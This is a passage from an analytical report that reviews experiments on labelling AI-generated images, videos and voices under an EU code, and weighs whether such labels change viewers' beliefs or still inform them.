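| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | 1,354 in the EU and US | True and false posts with images | Still images only |
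| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 877 in Germany | Real and AI-made images | Still images only |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 in the US | Arguments about policy | Text, which has its own rule |

The two studies with EU participants are the best guide to the effects of the EU's label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues put the label where the Code suggests and found no reliable difference between Europeans and Americans. Their finding that people treat the label as a sign of falsehood probably applies to the EU's label too, and its effects will probably also be modest.

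The warnings in the video experiments were much more conspicuous than a small "AI" icon in the corner, and often more strongly worded. The deepfake still influenced viewers a good deal despite these warnings, so an icon would probably reduce its influence less. The exact percentages do not carry over to a deepfake of a well-known minister, because the official in the experiments was fictional.

Older people are almost absent from the European samples. Only four of the 877 participants in Germany and nine of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' 682 EU participants were 65 or over. This matters because the Commission tells deployers to consider elderly viewers. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that older participants tended to rate AI-made images as more authentic, so labels could be especially useful to older people if they notice and understand the labels.

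All these experiments used written labels. A spoken notice before a cloned voice is harder to overlook than an icon, but listeners can't look back at it if their attention wanders. Results for images are therefore a poor guide to how labels work on radio and podcasts.

### Is a label worth having if beliefs do not change?

A label can also show people how a message was made, even when it gives them no reason to doubt the content. If a chief executive uses an avatar to congratulate staff on sales figures, the label should not change how much employees believe the figures. They still learn that their boss did not record the message, and some of them may care about that.

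Without a label, people can rarely find out whether content is AI-made. In a preliminary test for *AI-Generated Content Disclosure and Prolonged Short-Video Engagement*, only 17.3% of the people who viewed an AI-made reporter recognised it as AI-made. A participant in *Signals of Provenance* looked in the comments under a post to find out whether it was AI-made, but the commenters disagreed.

In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 75.7% of participants who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms and 13.5% did not. This is good evidence that people want labels, but not that labels help them, since the same labels had made participants slightly worse at judging claims. Some may want labels because they overestimate how well labels protect them.

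A label can be useful even if most viewers ignore it. A journalist who sees one can report that a video is artificial without hiring a forensic expert, and the person depicted can cite it when denying that they said the words. The deployer has also publicly acknowledged using AI, which makes it hard for them to claim later that the recording was real. Experiments that measure only the average viewer's beliefs don't capture these benefits.

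The argument that labels are useful because they inform people is strongest for deepfakes that aren't meant to deceive. It is much weaker for fraud or election lies. If a label tells someone that a minister's investment advice is fake and they invest anyway, they still lose the money.
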